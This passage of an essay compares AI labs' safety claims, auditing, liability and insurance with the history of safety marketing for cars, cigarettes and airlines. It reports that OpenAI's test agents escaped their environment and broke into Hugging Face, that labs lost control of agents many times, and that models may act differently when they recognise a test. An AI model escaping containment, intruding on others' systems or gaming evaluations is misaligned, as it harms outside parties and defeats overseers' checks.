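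The second November assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), contradicts Anthropic on one point. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement suggests that Anthropic did not control the review.

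Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the labs and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public disagreement is some evidence against the charge of closeness, but not against the charge that it lacks power. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, while METR can only publish, and a later disagreement could end its access.

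The federal government has started to ask for outside checks, but so far they are voluntary. In September, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. However, an auditor paid by the lab has a reason not to upset it.

Customers learn little about the product from either ratings or evaluators. METR's November work concerns what happens inside Anthropic, where a failure would mostly hurt people outside the company. A bank could read both the ratings and METR's work and still not know whether Claude would leak the bank's files.

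### What the law forbids a lab to say

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they comply (Fortune, 2026). The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a lab made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

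The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic was earning that much in less than half an hour at its early March 2026 rate, so the fine alone won't deter a frontier lab. Publishing the framework may matter more, because outsiders can then compare it with what the lab does. In February, for example, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its published framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as capable of facilitating serious cyber harm.

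The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, can act on ordinary promises that SB 53 doesn't cover, such as those about accuracy, privacy or protection for teenagers. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning likely to affect their choice. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, so it doesn't have to show that buyers pick chatbots for their safety, which would be hard to prove.

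Advertisers must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though in testing it was only 53% accurate on general text. The FTC's order barred the company from making such claims without reliable evidence but imposed no fine. This is typical, because the FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deceptive claim and has to wait until the company breaks an order.

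Vague praise carries less legal risk for an advertiser than a specific figure, though the figure is more useful to buyers. Courts treat unverifiable boasts as puffery, which reasonable buyers discount. OpenAI's claim that Astra was the world's "most aligned" model might count as puffery, but its statement that Astra attacked a decoy in 0% of cases is a factual claim that someone could prove false.

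### The suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state brought ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of putting speed and profit ahead of safety while "falsely assuring users it was safe".

On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. They accused the company of a "reckless pursuit of profit", according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. The states say OpenAI then abused that trust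 by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, tied these allegations to advertising, saying that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot coaches people to commit suicide.

OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter limits and parental controls. This defense is a comparative safety claim that parents can partly test.

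These cases could become expensive. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had already agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The cost depends largely on how courts count violations. If a Florida court treated each of 100,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means endangering or obstructing the community at large. The complaint says OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under close monitoring. It calls those statements "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public" because agents escaped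 from the test environment, broke into Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and were discovered only when Hugging Face raised the alarm.

In its complaint, California accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but says the company deliberately removes them during training and experiments. Customers could therefore have received the safeguards OpenAI advertised while strangers bore the risk from training and experiments. The state argues that those strangers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a lab's experiments.

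California also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of deceiving the public about the incidents.

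OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated with the attorney general. His first point has some force, since Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its own models had entered other organizations' systems. But it doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards.

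### Whether liability makes claims more believable

In theory, the threat of a lawsuit should deter some false safety claims and make the remaining ones more credible. Suppose a lab gains *G* from a false claim and has a probability *q* of paying a penalty *F*. Lying is profitable if *G* exceeds *qF*. With a penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of paying it, the expected cost is $100,000, less than a single large contract can bring in. With a penalty of $1 billion, even a 1% chance makes the expected cost $10 million. Buyers have reason to give the remaining claims more credence only if the expected penalty is large enough to deter dishonest labs.

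The weak term is *q*, because a false claim about alignment can go unnoticed for years. OpenAI's assurances, by contrast, came under scrutiny because an identifiable victim found the intruders. Liability should therefore add more credibility to a claim when someone harmed by its failure would know what happened. The cases against OpenAI are too new to show whether it does, and none has yet established that a safety claim was false.

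Liability may also make labs say less about safety, because even an honest lab can lose a lawsuit or spend years defending one. OpenAI stopped leading with alignment between September and November, while California was investigating the company, but the change has several other possible explanations. In October, OpenAI still called its protections industry-leading in its statement answering the eight states.

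A lab's promises are better evidence than its slogans, but once the law binds a lab to its published framework, the lab has a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. However, Anthropic blamed competition, as did some of the other labs, so the law may have played no part.

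OpenAI gave the figure of 80 incidents to the attorney general, who put it in the complaint's introduction and repeated it at a press conference. A lab with a similar count now has less reason to volunteer it.

Labs have more reason to disclose risks when the law punishes omissions as well as false statements. Anthropic described its models' intrusions in a share prospectus, where leaving out a known risk can lead to a lawsuit. Buyers of the model have no equivalent right to be told. Penalizing false advertising without also requiring labs to disclose particular facts may therefore leave customers with fewer and vaguer claims.

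### Insurance

By charging careless labs more, an insurer could give them a reason to be careful even if customers never noticed the difference. But insurance also makes a company less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage (moral hazard). Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes achieved this by enforcing safety codes and funding research. At other times they have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged clients to treat safety requirements as a formality.

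Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, since the market already puts some pressure on companies to protect their customers. Liability also deters companies least in these cases, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a lab with $100 billion in assets caused $1 trillion of damage, it would pay for at most a tenth of the loss, so it would have too little reason to prevent the rest. He prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the labs it covers, for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The labs would then have a financial interest in one another's safety. He thinks this is unlikely unless governments require it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the idea, though he says it didn't fund the research.

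Insurers show no public sign yet of charging less for a safer frontier model. Anthropic warned its investors that it might not find an insurer for the harm from a major AI incident, and without coverage, a lab can't earn a lower premium by being careful. The scores labs publish are also a poor basis for setting premiums. A test with no failures in 400 independent runs is consistent with any failure rate up to about 0.75%. For a client whose agents carry out a million similar tasks, that could mean anywhere from zero to about 7,500 failures.

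## How safety came to sell cars

AI labs have advertised safety for only a few years, too short a time to show whether it wins customers. Carmakers have been trying to sell cars on safety since 1955. Their first big attempt left many in the industry convinced that "Safety doesn't sell", in the words of The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*. By 1990 the same companies were heavily advertising airbags and antilock brakes.

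### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford introduced its 1956 models in September 1955 with a package of features called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches, a safer mirror and a steering wheel with a recessed hub. Seat belts and padding for the dashboard and sun visors were optional, at $25 for both or $16 for the padding alone. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and devoted a third of it to safety. Dealers received brochures with pictures of crashed Fords and crashed Chevrolets. A crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television.

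Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% from 1955 to 1956, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%, and its share of new registrations rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. General Motors' (GM's) share stayed at 50.8% and Chrysler's fell from 16.8% to 15.5%, so Ford probably gained more from Chrysler than from Chevrolet, the GM brand shown in Ford's crash pictures.

These figures make it hard to believe that safety drove buyers away, but they don't show that it attracted many. Ford promoted safety heavily for only about half the model year. Its share rose another two points in 1957, after the company had gone back to advertising styling and performance.

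Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence, because buyers paid for it separately. Ford said that buyers ordered padding in 45% of its 1956 cars, whereas only 4% of buyers had chosen power steering in its first year and 25% automatic transmission. Padding was a cheap option, however, so the comparison overstates how much buyers valued safety.

Ronan reports Ford's statement that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, but also gives a figure of 11.2%. On sales of about 1.47 million cars, the two figures differ by about 45,000 cars. Both are well above Ronan's estimate of 5% to 7% for the whole industry, but at least six in seven Ford buyers did not order them.

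Some buyers may have wanted seat belts but been unable to get them. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that buckle manufacturers were used to supplying about 50 a month when Ford needed 1,000 a day. In a survey of people who bought a 1956 Ford, 14% named safety as their most important reason for buying the car.

Buyers also had no way to tell a good belt from a bad one. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as options. Ford had compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 similar ones that didn't, and found about 60% less injury with belts. But no outside body published comparable results for rival cars.

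The campaign did push rivals to respond. GM had said it would not offer belts, then made them an option by late fall 1955.

### Why Ford stopped

In late January 1956 Ford's management ordered its publicists to play down safety, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Executives gave falling sales as the reason. Chevrolet had pulled ahead around the end of December, but it had also restyled its cars while Ford had barely changed its own.

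Others blame GM. They say a GM executive called Ford's head of sales to object that talk of crashes would put people off driving, and that GM also appealed to its former employees in senior jobs at Ford. Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure* mentions a third theory, that Ford had more exciting products to promote.

Ronan takes the details of GM's pressure from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked the industry's safety record. Ford's figures on padding and belts and McNamara's testimony about the shortage also come from Nader's book. A private telephone call is much harder for historians to confirm than a press release or a congressional hearing. The case against "safety doesn't sell" does not depend on Nader alone, because the sales and registration figures come from trade publications and the 11.2% from a Harvard dissertation.

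Ford stopped advertising safety but, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, still offered Lifeguard features on 1959 models. Ronan nevertheless thinks the retreat delayed seat belts by ten years and caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. That number could be right only if nearly everyone would have bought and worn belts. As late as 1982, only 11% of drivers wore theirs, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*.

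### How airbags became desirable

Nader's book gained a much larger audience after GM hired private investigators to look for damaging information about him. Daugherty's history of the affair recounts how the surveillance became a national scandal. In 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which set up an agency to write safety standards for all cars. The agency could now make safety equipment an entry requirement, whether or not buyers asked for it.

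Airbags took much longer to become a selling point. GM offered them on large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs from 1974 to 1976, for $181 to $300. It had equipment to make 100,000 such cars a year but built only 10,321 in three years. *Selling safety* (Judge, 1990) reports that some analysts thought airbags failed because GM had promoted them poorly to customers and dealers. The Wall Street Journal accused the company of actively discouraging sales, which Invention & Technology finds bizarre given how much GM had spent on engineering.

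Large organizations were among the next buyers. Time's *Iacocca Eyes New York* reports that Ford offered airbags to companies and the federal government before selling them to the public as an $815 option on two 1986 models. Fleet buyers had a financial incentive that a private motorist might not feel, since an employer pays when its employees get hurt.

The government and the carmakers fought for fifteen years over whether to require protection that works without any action by the driver. The final rule, issued in 1984, let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. They had to install one or the other in some 1987 models and in every new car by 1990. Automatic belts were cheaper, but many drivers found them awkward. Carmakers had to pay for one of the systems, and a company that chose airbags had something better to advertise.

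Chrysler took full advantage of this. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had said in 1972, when he was president of Ford, that safety doesn't sell. In 1988 Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six car lines (Automotive Fleet, 1988) and ran advertisements with his picture and the line "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" For the 1990 model year, Chrysler planned airbags for every car it built in America. The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Bag Numbers Balloon As Rules Tighten* reported that Ford planned them for half its cars and GM for about one in six.

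Cost gave American companies another reason to talk about airbags. Judge reports that they raised 1990 prices by an average of $805, partly because of airbags. Japanese rivals, most of which had chosen automatic belts, raised theirs by $205. Insurers' discounts for airbags saved most drivers only $10 to $35 a year. At $35 a year, a driver would have needed 23 years to recover the $815 Ford had charged for the option.

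Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, studied how much buyers would pay for airbags and how carmakers responded. They found that willingness to pay rose as news of real crashes spread through the media and among friends. In one such crash, in March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons collided nearly head-on in Virginia at a closing speed of 70 miles per hour. Both airbags inflated, and both drivers walked away. Most owners never learn firsthand whether an airbag works, but they can learn from other people's crashes.

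Mannering and Winston conclude that the market worked efficiently, and they question the value of safety regulation. Their finding about demand is plausible, but carmakers were selling airbags under a rule that already required either airbags or automatic belts. Congress didn't vote to require airbags until 1991, when manufacturers were already replacing automatic belts with them.

Buyers wanted airbags most, even though seat belts protected them better. A 1989 GM study estimated that seat belts alone prevented 42% of deaths and that adding an airbag raised this to 47% for drivers. An airbag without a belt prevented only 18%. But an airbag, unlike a belt, doesn't require any effort on each trip.

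### What buyers said, and what Cadillac found

Surveys suggest that interest in safety grew during the 1980s, though the answers depend heavily on the question. Chrysler's research for 1981 found that 64% of buyers considered safety features "extremely important", according to WardsAuto, a trade magazine. By 1999 the figure had reached 84%. Ford's analysts, however, found in 1981 that customers ranked safety near the bottom of a dozen selling points. Both 1981 findings can be true, because buyers can consider safety important and still put price and styling first.

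In a more useful test, Cadillac advertised antilock brakes and reinforced doors in ten markets and kept its usual appeal to luxury elsewhere. Sales rose twice as much in the ten markets as elsewhere. Judge doesn't say how large the increases were or how Cadillac chose the markets, so the test doesn't show how many extra cars the safety message sold. But the cars were the same in both groups, and Cadillac had fitted several of these features for years without mentioning them.

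The buyers had changed too. Baby boomers were now raising children, and analysts told Judge that parenthood had made them more concerned about safety. An advertisement that failed in 1956 might have worked in 1989 even if no law had changed.

WardsAuto reports that interest in safety also cooled when nearly all new vehicles were available with two airbags and antilock brakes. Those features had set cars apart for a few years, but then every manufacturer had to offer them to compete.

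### Volvo's brand and its reinforced car

Volvo kept safety as a selling point for much longer. It introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design, so it kept its reputation for safety even after the belt was no longer an advantage. By 1990 Volvo was spending more than half its advertising budget on promoting safety, and it credited this approach for a rise in its American sales in a year when other European brands lost ground. It could also cite insurers' findings that drivers of its most expensive models had exceptionally low death rates.

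That year Volvo damaged its reputation with a faked demonstration. In a television advertisement, a giant truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of cars and crushed all but the Volvo. The voice-over, quoted in Baue's *Volvo Cars of North America*, said that a Volvo 240 had "ruined an otherwise perfect car-crushing exhibition" on June 12, 1990. The production team had reinforced the Volvo and removed roof pillars from the other cars.

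Volvo said it had only just learned of the changes and attributed them to its advertising agency and the production company. A spokesman called the advertisement a dramatization of a real event in Vermont in 1988. The Texas attorney general, Jim Mattox, replied that the advertisement would have been illegal in his state even if it had been labeled a dramatization (Deseret News, *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in*, 1990). The Federal Trade Commission later fined Volvo and the agency $150,000 each (Los Angeles Times, *Volvo Makes Smash Return*).

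Volvo faked evidence that its cars were unusually safe, although the claim had some real support and may well have been true. Viewers could not tell faked evidence from real evidence. They needed someone outside the company to crash cars under the same conditions and publish the results.

### Crash tests and stars

The US government had begun doing this in 1979. Its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crashed cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, compared with 30 in the test every car must pass to go on sale. Most of the cars in the agency's first consumer guide "simply failed", according to one of the guide's co-authors, quoted in Kids and Cars' *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*. In the 1990s the agency converted its measurements into ratings of one to five stars, which buyers could understand at a glance. The stars now appear on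 a label that every new car must carry.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, introduced its own frontal crash test in 1995. Only part of the car's front hits the barrier, which puts more strain on one side of the structure. The institute has since added tests for side impacts, roof strength and narrower frontal collisions, and it gives the best performers a Top Safety Pick badge.

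Ford again built a major campaign around safety. Its Windstar minivan seemed doomed in 1997 because it lacked the second sliding door that competitors offered. Ford advertised the van's five-star crash results, and the Windstar gained market share. Honda later asked people at a consumer clinic what came to mind when they thought of Ford, and almost all said "five-star".

Ford had made a similar pitch in 1956, also with a car that lagged its rivals in other ways. This time, buyers could compare the Windstar's government score with those of other minivans. Toyota began showing a smashed Sienna in its own advertisements, and Honda prepared to promote its star ratings. A Honda spokesman told WardsAuto that "it was obvious Ford was making great headway selling that safety message".

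### Whether ratings change sales

Researchers have had trouble separating the effect of a rating from everything else that makes a car popular. Their results also vary with the kind of publicity they study.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pruitt and Hoffer, 2004 | Market shares and share prices around televised IIHS crash tests | No effect |
| IIHS survey of Volvo dealers | Sales in the weeks before and after a good result in 2012 | Volvo S60 up 41%; all Volvos up 18% |
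| Cicchino, 2013 | Sales in the weeks before and after good and poor results | Subaru Forester up 14%; Jeep Patriot down 2% |
| Duong and Scott, 2025 | Texas registrations with and without an award, 2014–2019 | Demand up about 11% |

*Crash test dummies* (Pruitt and Hoffer, 2004) examined crash tests that NBC broadcast on *Dateline*. Injury claims closely followed the test results within each class of vehicle, so the broadcasts contained useful information, but neither buyers nor investors reacted. Pruitt and Hoffer suggest that NBC's presentation of the tests may be partly to blame.

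The institute's own surveys found much larger effects. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after the Subaru Forester did well in a new test and the Jeep Patriot did badly. More customers asked about the Forester, but interest in the Patriot hardly changed. The institute's earlier *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* had also found higher sales after a good result.

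These surveys are weak evidence of a lasting effect. They compare one week with the next, cover only the dealers who supplied figures, and come from the organization that runs the tests. Sales of all Subarus rose by 11%, almost as much as sales of the Forester. The good result may have helped the whole brand, or Subaru may have had a good week for some other reason.

In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) found a better way to isolate the award's effect. The insurers change the requirements for a Top Safety Pick almost every year, so the same test results can earn the award one year and miss it the next. Controlling for each car's test results, Duong and Scott used these changes to estimate that the award raised demand by about 11%, enough to lift a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. As a check, they tested whether meeting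 earlier years' requirements affected current sales and found no significant effect.

The 11% includes the effect of any extra advertising by carmakers and dealers who won the badge, so buyers may be responding partly to the advertising. That could help explain why the *Dateline* broadcasts had no visible effect, since a manufacturer can promote a badge all year and a broadcast lasts one evening. A change of 0.06 percentage points would also be easy to miss in market-share data.

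An 11% effect is possible even if most buyers don't care about ratings. Transport for NSW, the transport agency of New South Wales, Australia, found that only 7% of consumers put safety ratings among their top three priorities. Safety mattered more when people drew up a shortlist than when they started looking. A small group of buyers who switch between otherwise similar cars can be worth a lot to a manufacturer.

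### Building cars for the test

Once ratings affected sales, carmakers began designing for them. Chrysler was close to launching a new minivan when it saw how well Ford's star ratings were working as marketing. "We didn't realize it was going to be such a big marketing issue," an insider told WardsAuto. A full redesign would have delayed the van by at least six months and cost millions of dollars, so engineers made smaller changes. In the company's own tests, these raised the side-impact score for rear passengers from three stars to four.

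Engineers doubted that an extra star meant much. Ford's own safety chief, Helen Petrauskas, guessed that the stars correlated little with results in real crashes, though she thought companies should compete on them because customers cared. GM's Robert Lange said that a more forceful side airbag might earn GM a fifth star but could injure a child sitting too close to it. The main frontal test is also unusually severe. About 98% of frontal crashes in the United States happen at lower speeds than the test, according to *A market systems analysis of the U.S. sport utility vehicle market*, and a car tuned for the test may protect people less well in milder crashes.

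The insurers' test has a better record. IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004) found that drivers of poorly rated vehicles were significantly more likely to die in real frontal crashes. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) examined fatal accidents from 1991 to 2011. More models than usual had major redesigns in 1995, the year the test began, which suggests that manufacturers were preparing for it. Death rates showed no trend among vehicles redesigned before that year but fell among those redesigned later. The study attributes a 10% reduction in driver deaths in head-on collisions to the test, a fifth of the total improvement in that period. Designing for a test can save lives if the test resembles fatal crashes.

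A simple badge leaves carmakers little reason to exceed its requirements. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) analyzed US car sales from 2013 to 2017 and found that buyers responded to the Top Safety Pick badge but not to the detailed scores behind it. Cars with the badge averaged 7.88 driver deaths per million vehicles each quarter, compared with 9.95 for cars without it. The safest design had an estimated rate of 5.54 but received the same badge as a design that barely qualified.

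In a simulation, Liu and colleagues replaced the badge with a precise score. Deaths fell by 7.4% because some buyers switched to safer cars, or by 5.2% if prices also adjusted. The researchers assumed that buyers would give a precise score as much attention as a badge, which may be optimistic given how thoroughly buyers ignored the detailed scores. The insurers deal with part of the problem by tightening their requirements.

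### The order of events

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | Ford's Lifeguard campaign | Advertising |
| 1966 | Federal safety act | Law |
| 1979 | First government crash ratings | Measurement |
| 1984 | Rule requiring airbags or automatic belts | Law |
| 1988 | Chrysler's airbag campaign | Advertising |
| 1990s | Star ratings and the insurers' frontal test | Measurement |
| Late 1990s | Ford's five-star Windstar campaign | Advertising |

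Ford advertised safety in 1956, before there was a federal standard or a public crash test. The campaigns that lasted came after both. The law required a minimum level of protection in every car, so a company that provided it no longer bore a cost that its rivals avoided. Crash ratings then showed buyers which cars did better than the minimum. This sequence alone doesn't prove that the standard and the ratings made the later campaigns work, because buyers had also grown older and airbags had become cheaper and more reliable. Still, AI labs that advertise scores from their own tests are in much the same position as Ford in 1956.

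American crash ratings have mainly measured how well a car protects its occupants, including the driver, who is often the buyer. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* describes its crash ratings for 2011 to 2025 in those terms. A large car can score well and still be dangerous to people outside it. Duong and Scott estimate that a collision with a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises a driver's risk of a fatal crash by about 31% of the average risk.

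Both US rating organizations compare frontal protection only among vehicles of similar weight. This hides an advantage of heavy cars from buyers, but Duong and Scott argue that the practice protects other people. If ratings rewarded weight, buyers would have a reason to choose heavier cars as other cars grew heavier. Duong and Scott calculate that a 100-pound increase in average weight would lead buyers to add another 7 pounds.

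The government's ratings took even longer to cover pedestrians. According to Consumer Reports, Congress ordered changes in 2021, and NHTSA then announced that it planned to add pedestrian protection starting in the 2026 model year. That start date would come 47 years after the agency's first crash ratings for occupants.

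## Cigarettes, airlines, table saws and medicine packaging

Crash ratings gave carmakers a safety score worth competing on, because the better tests resembled real crashes. Cigarette makers also competed on a score, but it didn't accurately reflect what smokers inhaled. Airlines avoid the subject of safety. The big saw makers turned down a device that protects users' fingers. Tylenol recovered from a mass poisoning partly by using a sealed bottle.

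### Cigarettes and the smoking machine

By the early 1950s, medical studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The disease usually takes decades to appear, so a smoker can't tell from experience whether one brand does less damage than another. Cigarette makers reassured smokers with filters, and filter cigarettes grew from less than 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half in 1960.

Companies also advertised low figures for tar, the sticky residue of the smoke. They measured tar in different ways, which made comparisons between brands unreliable, according to a court ruling cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trade Commission Guidance Regarding Tar and Nicotine Yields in Cigarettes* (2008). In 1955 the FTC said it would accept claims about tar only with "competent scientific proof". In 1960 it persuaded the companies to stop advertising tar figures.

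In 1966 the FTC reversed itself and told cigarette makers that they could state tar and nicotine figures if they used one standard test, the Cambridge Filter Method, and made no health claims. In the test, a machine takes a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length (FTC, Federal Register, 2008). The agency knew that people don't smoke this way, but it wanted a standard way to compare cigarettes, and most health officials then believed that less tar would mean less cancer.

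Makers lowered their scores partly with ventilated filters, which have tiny holes that let in air and dilute each puff. The machine leaves the holes open, but smokers often cover some of them with their lips or fingers. When the smoke is weaker, smokers also take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they need. If half of each puff is air, the machine draws 17.5 milliliters of undiluted smoke a minute. A smoker who leaves the holes open but takes a 50-milliliter puff every 30 seconds draws 50 milliliters of undiluted smoke a minute, almost three times as much.

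By the FTC's count, cigarettes with tar scores of 15 milligrams or less rose from about 2% of American sales in 1967 to more than half in 1981. But in 2001 an expert panel for the National Cancer Institute found no evidence that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Light cigarettes may even have done harm, if smokers switched to them instead of quitting.

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *FTC Cigarette Testing Guidance Must Be Rescinded* says tobacco companies knew early on that the FTC test was flawed. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, had already ruled in August 2006 that the major makers had defrauded the public for decades, in part by selling light and low-tar cigarettes as less harmful when they knew otherwise. She ordered them to stop using the words "light" and "low-tar", but the order did not take effect while they appealed.

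The FTC had its own doubts by the 1990s. In 1997 it proposed changes to the test, but the makers opposed them and health agencies asked it to wait for a broader review. It withdrew the 1966 guidance in November 2008. All four major American makers objected, and Philip Morris warned that companies would each pick their own method and start another "tar derby", the nickname for the advertising contest of the late 1950s. The warning was reasonable, but the common method had given official standing to a misleading number. The Associated Press quoted the FTC's Jon Leibowitz as saying that makers could no longer wrap their ratings in "a cloak of government sponsorship".

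In 2009, Congress banned the words "light", "mild" and "low" from cigarette labels and advertising, effective June 2010. Manufacturers switched to color names, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

An AI model that recognizes a test may behave differently in use, much as a ventilated cigarette delivered less smoke to a testing machine than to a smoker. But cigarette makers at least all used the same test after 1966, while AI labs mostly choose their own.

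### Why airlines stay quiet

Plane crashes are so rare that passengers can learn very little about an airline's safety from its record. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites an estimate that the risk of death on a flight with an airline from a traditionally rich country was about 1 in 14 million between 2000 and 2007. At that rate, an airline with a million flights a year would average the equivalent of one crash with no survivors every 14 years. A rival with as many flights and twice the risk would still have about a 24% chance of going a decade without one.

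By the 1930s, airlines followed unwritten rules that kept danger out of their advertising, according to research by the historian Richard Popp described in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026). Their advertisements could not show mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash.

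An airline that boasts about its safety record may scare people away from flying altogether, so that both it and its rivals lose customers. Savage says that airlines hint at safety instead, for example by praising their mechanics' experience. Savage also summarizes a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999, which found that an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash. Traffic on other airlines also fell temporarily, by 5%.

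Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijacking and bombing threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The airline closed three years later, but it had been losing money for years, so its collapse is weak evidence about the advertising's effect.

American passengers seem to react less to crashes than Taiwanese passengers did. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand expected without them. It found little or no effect before the US government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterward. Savage puts the loss at 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, compared with about 55% in Taiwan. The true American figure could be higher, because an airline may cut fares after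 a crash to keep its customers.

Lost customers matter because they are the part of a crash's cost that an airline can't insure against. Borenstein and Zimmerman also found that share prices fell after crashes. The drop was statistically significant but averaged only about $4.5 million in share value, very little compared with the total cost to society.

Investors seem to distinguish carelessness from bad luck. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney's 1989 paper "Crisis in the Cockpit?" found that share prices fell after a crash when the airline was at fault and barely moved when it wasn't. This gives airlines some financial reason to be careful. But Savage writes that crashes appear to have a limited long-term effect on share prices. Scheraga and Ornstein's *Market forces and airline safety* found large price movements but attributed them to short-term investing, and concluded that these movements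 give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

Flying is nevertheless extremely safe, so airlines must have other reasons to be careful. Savage thinks passengers can't rank ordinary airlines by safety but do recognize and avoid a notorious one. The government also kept its safety rules when it deregulated fares, so airlines must meet a high safety standard to enter the market. Financial trouble can still weaken safety. Savage reports that Nancy Rose studied 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and estimated that a drop in profitability from average to one standard deviation below average raised the accident rate by 7.5%. The effect appeared only among small and midsize airlines.

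Safety may influence which airline passengers choose when the differences in risk are much larger. Savage points to routes between continents, where airlines from rich countries compete with some from developing countries whose risk is about 17 times as high. He has no figures on whether passengers pay more for the safer flight.

Gioino thinks Anthropic's Dario Amodei is making a mistake that airlines avoid when he presents his lab as safe, because this implies that AI in general is not. But passengers can take an airline's safety for granted partly because the government must certify the airline before it flies, while US law requires no such approval before a lab releases a frontier model.

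### A saw that stops at a finger

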